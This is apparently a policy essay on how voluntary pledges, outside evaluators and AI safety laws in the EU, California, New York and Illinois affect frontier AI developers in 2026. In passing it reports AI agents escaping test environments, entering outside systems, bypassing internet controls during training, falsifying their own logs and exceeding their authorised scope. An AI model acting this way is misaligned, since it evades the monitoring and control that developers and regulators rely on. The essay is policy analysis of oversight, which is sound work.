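Anthropic replaced the pledge with a commitment to publish regular Risk Reports and plans for its safety work. Outsiders can check these more easily than a promise to stop in a future emergency. In May, for example, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on automated research. It then published an updated review, expecting Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. But the new commitment offers less protection than a promise to stop if a report is alarming.

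### The pauses of 2026

Companies stopped some work several times in 2026, though no law required it. In its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says that after the Hugging Face break-in it paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

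On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past the company's internet controls during training. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Eight days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

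The shelved release is the best evidence that voluntary restraint can work. The company kept a finished product off the market because of a bad test result, as safety frameworks are supposed to ensure, and presumably gave up a good deal of revenue. The other pauses cost less and lasted only weeks. They followed incidents, and the companies decided when it was safe to resume. Outsiders know about these pauses mainly from the companies' own statements. None of these cases shows what a company would do if it had to stop for a year while a rival caught up.

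In a September essay, Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, but Anthropic did not commit to slowing down alone. Its own development was meanwhile speeding up by a factor of 1.5 to 2.8, according to a METR estimate in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic broke no promise by speeding up, though readers of the essay could easily have expected it not to.

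### Letting outsiders in

Amodei's one firm commitment was to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". By early December both companies had taken some steps toward this.

Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication in negotiations as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Within days, Anthropic had become more flexible.

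On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the safety or inner workings of AI models. The table compares three of the arrangements.

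| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scale** | Six people | Six people for four months | A small pilot of six weeks |
| **Access** | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff, without customer data or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| **Publication** | Narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public | Redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions, and no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

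OpenAI has not yet given the access Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's team can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. METR's first task covers a single large training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is less than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual assessors. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Transluce's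 account confirms that OpenAI has this role.

OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It may do so, since it plans a longer assessment with Transluce in early 2027. Some of the terms are also better than they look. Apollo can explain publicly how the limits on its work affected its conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused and give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

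Anthropic has done more of what it promised, though so far only for METR. It is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should act as an AI company's embedded evaluator while doing other significant business with it. METR avoids most of this problem because it is funded by donations and takes no fees from the companies, although they give it free use of their models.

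### What outsiders could verify

OpenAI's programme has hardly started. Transluce begins work in early December and cannot finish before January, and Apollo's four months of work will last until at least March. The signatories of the White House Accord have until the end of the year to hire auditors, so it is also too early to say whether they have kept that promise.

From July to August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring agents. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive passages, and the evaluators had no right to disclose any removals. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

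The second exercise, METR's November study of Anthropic's progress, made public information that no company had to reveal and that was awkward for Anthropic to publish, given its chief executive's call to slow down. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the company "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details would have helped competitors go faster too. He may well be right, in which case companies have their best excuse for withholding the evidence most relevant to extinction risk.

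Evaluators also learn a great deal from employees who speak openly. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information, according to a repost of CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to tell evaluators about problems.

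When it announced its partnership with Accenture, Anthropic said that evaluators could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments (Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)). The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the four assessments at OpenAI examine models and safeguards, not whether the company keeps its commitments. An assessor could confirm that a monitoring system works well without checking whether staff act on its alarms. OpenAI's on-call staff failed to act on alarms a few weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Even evaluators with full access would face a scientific problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative about how a model will behave outside the test.

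### When promises hold

Other industries have relied on voluntary promises for longer than AI companies have. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care, under which they promised to improve their environmental and safety practices. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied it in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than comparable companies that had not joined. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expense to others.

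Leading AI companies look better than the chemical companies did. On the White House scorecard, members of the industry association scored well above the rest. But Wang and colleagues counted published evidence of effort, whereas King and Lenox measured pollution. Counting environmental policies might have made the chemical companies look good too. There is no equivalent of an emissions register for loss of control. However, only a handful of companies build frontier models, so it is harder for each to hide behind the others than it was for a chemical company.

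Ethical guidelines are meant to influence the people who write the software. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested this in 2018 with the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society. They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical dilemmas and told some of them to consider the code. It had no observable effect on their answers. The dilemmas were hypothetical, and a code may still help an employee who wants to object to a manager's order. But the result gives little reason to think that publishing principles is enough to change what developers do.

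A simple calculation helps explain which AI promises have lasted. Suppose keeping a promise costs a company *c*, and breaking it costs *L* if people find out, which happens with probability *p*. A company that cares only about money keeps the promise if *c* is less than *pL*. In the invented example below, the company has promised to publish a risk report and to pause for three months if a test goes badly.

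| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Chance that a breach comes out | Loss if it does | Expected loss from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Publish a report** | $5 million | 100% | $50 million | $50 million |
| **Pause for three months** | $3 billion | 30% | $1 billion | $300 million |

The company publishes the report but breaks the promise to pause. Embedded evaluators might raise the chance of discovery to 100 percent, but the expected loss would still be only $1 billion, less than the $3 billion cost of pausing. A $4 billion fine would raise the total loss to $5 billion, and pausing would then be cheaper as long as breaches were discovered more than 60 percent of the time. Checking is enough to secure a cheap promise, but an expensive one also needs a penalty or managers who would keep it anyway.

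Such managers may exist, since the people who run these companies would die in an extinction too, and OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. But a manager who believes that a rival will build the dangerous model anyway has little personal reason to stop. The pause pledges weakened in this way, while the promises to publish reports and admit evaluators, which are specific and require companies to give up much less, have partly held.

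A government can also make a company's promise more reliable without passing a new law, if the company needs something from it. OpenAI needed the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. They obtained 20 concessions in return, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires the new corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. The attorneys general could refuse OpenAI something valuable, a power the White House lacked when it collected signatures in 2023 and again in 2026.

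## Do binding laws change what AI developers do?

The White House could only ask companies to sign voluntary commitments, but the European Union and three American states have passed laws with penalties. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all address catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models. None is specifically about extinction, but all four cover models that escape human control.

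### What the four laws require

The AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold in the European Union, wherever their makers are based. Its strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 55, the makers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission.

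The Commission's code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to examine each model for four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it meets the Act's requirements.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the three American laws share a template. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve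 a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Makers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
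| **California, SB 53** | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | As in California | As in California, but report within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
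| **Illinois, SB 315** | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027, audits from January 2028 |

The difference between the thresholds matters in practice, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, is above the European threshold but below the American one.

### A filing instead of a licence

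None of the four laws requires developers to get approval before training or releasing a model. New York's law comes closest to a licensing requirement. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. But the only contents the law lists for the statement are names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the developer does not have to show that its model is safe.

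In Europe, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Signatories of the code also give the AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time they release it, but they don't have to wait for an answer. The Commission can later evaluate the model and order its maker to restrict, withdraw or recall it. None of the three state laws gives a regulator this power, so the AI Act is the most precautionary of the four, even though the Commission has to find the problem itself.

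Legislators in California and New York considered stricter rules than the ones that became law. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California passed a much narrower law, which a California State Assembly committee analysis calls "a very light-touch approach". In New York, an earlier version of the RAISE Act would have banned developers from releasing any model they judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The final law has no such ban. Legislators had also removed a requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

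The state laws mainly turn frontier safety frameworks from voluntary documents into enforceable ones. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework. The attorney general can also sue over materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

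Under the California and New York laws, the company still decides what to promise in its framework. Suppose one developer writes that it will stop training any model that can copy itself to outside computers, and another writes that it will "consider appropriate measures". Tests show that both have built such a model, and both keep training. Only the first has clearly broken its framework, so the law gives companies a reason to be vague. New York tries to limit this by requiring a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, whereas California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. The European duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies whatever the company has promised.

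A company can also change its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. California could penalise a company for ignoring such a pledge while it was in the company's framework, but SB 53 doesn't forbid the company to remove it.

### Did companies have to report the 2026 incidents?

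The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) noted in August 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents that summer. Of the four laws, only the Californian and European ones were in force at the time.

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. OpenAI detected suspicious activity from the Hugging Face break-in on 19 July, so it would have had until about 3 August to report the break-in if it qualified.

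| Kind of incident | Does the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| **Theft of model weights, or tampering with them, that causes death or injury** | No |
| **Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true** | Probably not, because the damage was far below $1 billion and the reports mention no casualties |
| **Loss of control that causes death or injury** | No |
| **A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk** | Possibly |

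The last category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. This exception probably would not help OpenAI, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability and the agents falsified some of their logs on their own. It is less clear whether the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, since the falsification was small in scale. OpenAI would make that judgment first. If it decided that the incident did not qualify, the attorney general would have to learn of the incident some other way before challenging the decision.

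A law meant to prevent catastrophes should make companies report near misses. California could do this by dropping the requirement that a loss of control cause death or injury before it must be reported. Companies would then have to report any loss of control, and officials could decide how serious it was. Officials would receive more trivial reports, but the number should be manageable because only a handful of companies build frontier models.

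The OpenAI agent that got past internet controls on 20 September is also hard to classify. The exception for tests does not apply because the agent was in training, but bypassing a filter may not count as deception. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish a report when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because that duty begins when a developer makes a model available to others. The model could still appear in the confidential summaries of risks from internal use that large developers normally send to the Office of Emergency Services every three months.

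The European rules give a stronger reason to report the July break-in. The code of practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks involving the model, so the report would have been due about 24 July. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some of the agents ran on an unreleased model. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Act didn't cover at least part of the incident.

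New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, but they copy California's four categories of reportable incident. A developer would have less time to report a similar break-in in 2027, and the break-in would be just as hard to classify.

California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of them until 1 January 2027. The summary will give only anonymised totals, so the public may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report. Two of the bodies looking into the break-in, the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate subcommittee, enforce none of the four laws. Most of what is publicly known about the break-in comes from OpenAI's account and from the evaluators it gave access to.

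SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which is relevant to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff in October. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors, or colleagues with authority to investigate. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

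Two of the dismissed employees say they were dismissed for their contact with outside evaluators, who are not on SB 53's list. Even if they are right, this part of the law may not protect them, although other Californian employment law might. An employee who wants SB 53's protection can instead take the concern to the attorney general or an authorised colleague.

### Too early to judge enforcement

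New York and Illinois cannot yet fine anyone under their new laws, so the lack of fines there is not evidence of how strict regulators are. The European Commission's power to fine makers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI noticed the break-in. Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Of the four, only California could impose penalties throughout 2026. Eleven months is enough time for the attorney general to open a case, but often not for a court to decide it. New York will publish its first summary of incidents in January 2028, and the Illinois bill schedules that state's first summary for a year later. Until these summaries appear, outsiders can judge mainly what companies publish.

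It is hard to tell from published safety frameworks whether the law changed what developers do. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, so if those companies publish frameworks in 2026, this does not show that the law made them do it. The law's effect should be clearer on companies that used to publish little. About half a year after SB 53 took effect, the Future of Life Institute still graded xAI's framework well below Anthropic's, which suggests that requiring frameworks has not made them all similarly good.

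The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The institute had earlier criticised precautionary regulation, so its support shows how little the state laws restrict development. The laws may still help by making it harder for a company to stop publishing when it has bad news.

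### Are the penalties large enough?

A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine, in about 26 minutes. It takes in $3 million, New York's maximum for a repeated violation, in about 80 minutes. The European maximum is 3 percent of yearly revenue, or $600 million, which equals 11 days' revenue.

Keeping the promise to pause for three months in the earlier example cost $3 billion. None of these fines would outweigh that cost, even if the regulator was certain to discover the breach. A state could fine the company for each of several violations, and a court case would damage its reputation. But these penalties are more likely to make a company publish a report than halt a profitable project.

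The Commission's power to remove a model from the market is a stronger threat. If a quarter of the company's revenue came from Europe, losing three months of European sales would cost $1.25 billion, about twice the maximum fine. That is still less than the pause would cost, and the company could keep training the model for sale elsewhere.

The law that changed a developer's behaviour most quickly in 2026 was an export control law, not an AI safety law. A June order under it led Anthropic to disable two models. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a campaigner's essay, takes this as a sign that the government sees the danger to national security, but argues that such controls fall far short of what superintelligence requires. The episode shows that a developer will obey a direct order about a model on its own servers, but not that a duty to publish plans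 would make the developer more careful.

### Can the laws keep up with the technology?

The compute thresholds will need updating as training methods improve. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation and can designate a model below that threshold as posing a systemic risk.

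The revenue threshold leaves another gap. A start-up could raise billions from investors and train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations without selling anything. SB 53 would require it to report critical incidents but not to write a safety framework. The civil penalties in California and New York apply only to large developers, so the start-up would not face them if it failed to report. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be necessary.

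The regulators also have limited means of checking what companies tell them. California and Illinois send the reports to emergency management agencies, whose usual work includes natural disasters. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write additional reporting rules. The state will charge developers for the office's costs, which should help it hire specialists. The European Commission can test a model, but neither the Californian nor the New York law gives officials a general right to do so, and they must therefore rely heavily on the company's own account.

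Illinois adds an outside audit, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls a move from transparency to independent verification. Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed its first chamber, the auditor and the company may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

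Illinois's audit conditions are stricter than some of the companies' voluntary arrangements. Unlike OpenAI's embedded evaluators, an Illinois auditor will check whether the company keeps its commitments. But the company may forbid the auditor to take notes or copy documents, and even the state receives a redacted report.

An audit of this kind also cannot show that a model is safe, because a company may faithfully follow a weak plan. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says transparency laws leave companies "grading their own homework". It proposes independent crash tests of the models, with the government deciding how much risk is acceptable. The author's organisation developed this proposal, so it has an interest in promoting it. The criticism is sound, but evaluators can't yet reliably test models for loss of control.

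The state laws build on frameworks that the companies invented, which revives the worry about regulatory capture. But each new state law has required more than the one before. New York shortened the reporting deadline and charged developers for supervision, and Illinois restored the audit requirement that New York had dropped. If large companies control the process, they have not kept the requirements from rising above California's.

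Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, does not expect stricter rules to drive companies out of New York. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, he compares them with the state's cybersecurity regulations, which also require companies to run a security programme, document it and report breaches. Wall Street firms did not move to Delaware to avoid those regulations. This is good evidence that companies can tolerate such rules, but it does not show whether the rules prevented many breaches.

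### State laws and federal pre-emption

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, a rule called pre-emption. Congress could therefore replace the three state laws with a national one, or block them without replacing them.

Congress has twice considered blocking state AI regulation. In 2025 a federal budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing such regulation, which the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* condemned as a last-minute provision. The US Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That November, 36 state attorneys general from both parties opposed a similar measure in the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), and it failed too. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a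 task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Illinois passed its own AI law seven months later.

Supporters of pre-emption want companies to have one set of rules. Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, argues that the Constitution gives Congress the lead on commerce between states and that paperwork favours companies that can afford it. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, also see a growing patchwork of state laws. For frontier developers, these laws are still fairly uniform because the three states use nearly the same definitions. The $500 million revenue threshold spares small companies most of the work. The burden would grow if other states passed laws with different definitions.

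The states have also made it easier for Congress to reduce duplicate paperwork without abolishing state protections. In California, a company can meet its duty to report incidents by following a federal rule that the state recognises as at least equally strict. Illinois would extend this to its whole law if the federal rules include equivalent audits.

A LawAI commentary accepts that a federal law could be better in principle, but argues that people who reject state laws in favour of federal action should be able to describe a better law and have reason to expect Congress to pass it. This is a strong objection to pre-empting state laws without replacing them, which would leave the country relying on companies' promises. It is a weaker objection to a federal law with real duties, because a national regulator could hire more experts and its authority would not depend on which states a company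 does business in.

*The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that unless Congress acts, states have a political opportunity and a moral duty to protect their citizens. A legal duty binds a company's rivals too, unlike the company's own decision to slow down, but a state law cannot slow a developer that operates entirely abroad. When he signed the Illinois law, Governor JB Pritzker gave a more partisan reason for state action, saying that many in Washington are "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation (Capitol News Illinois).

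### What the new Congress can do

At the start of December 2026, the United States still has no federal statute on catastrophic risk that binds frontier developers. According to the lawyer Jonathan Tam, the administration has favoured voluntary safeguards, while members of both parties have proposed bills for compulsory audits, incident reports, tests before release and ways to suspend dangerous systems. President Trump opposes binding federal legislation.

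Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 250 of 435 House seats, according to 80,000 Hours. If they all vote together, they need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, the Senate's procedure for blocking a bill. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

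Public opinion should help binding laws pass, since four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if they slow development, and support is almost as high among Republicans. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours nevertheless expects a veto-proof majority only for fairly modest measures. One is a precautionary rule requiring companies to protect their model weights from theft by China before they train more powerful models, though many supporters would vote for it out of rivalry with China.

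Congress can attach AI measures to bills that a president finds hard to veto, such as those that fund the government or the military. Wiblin suggests using such a bill to pay for a larger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models and might eventually regulate them. The Senate can reject nominees for important posts. Both chambers can question company staff under oath, for example about how much compute their company is using to train its models and whether it has kept embarrassing safety tests secret.

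Hearings could fill some of the gaps in the state laws, because Congress can ask about any incident, even one outside California's definition, but they cannot make a company change its plans. Wiblin thinks such measures will not be enough and wants California to take much larger steps while Congress is stuck.

The party balance in Congress also protects the state laws, because a bill that abolished them without a replacement would need Democratic votes in both chambers. If Congress and the president cannot agree on a federal law, the states will probably keep writing the main American rules on catastrophic AI risk until at least January 2029, when the next president takes office.
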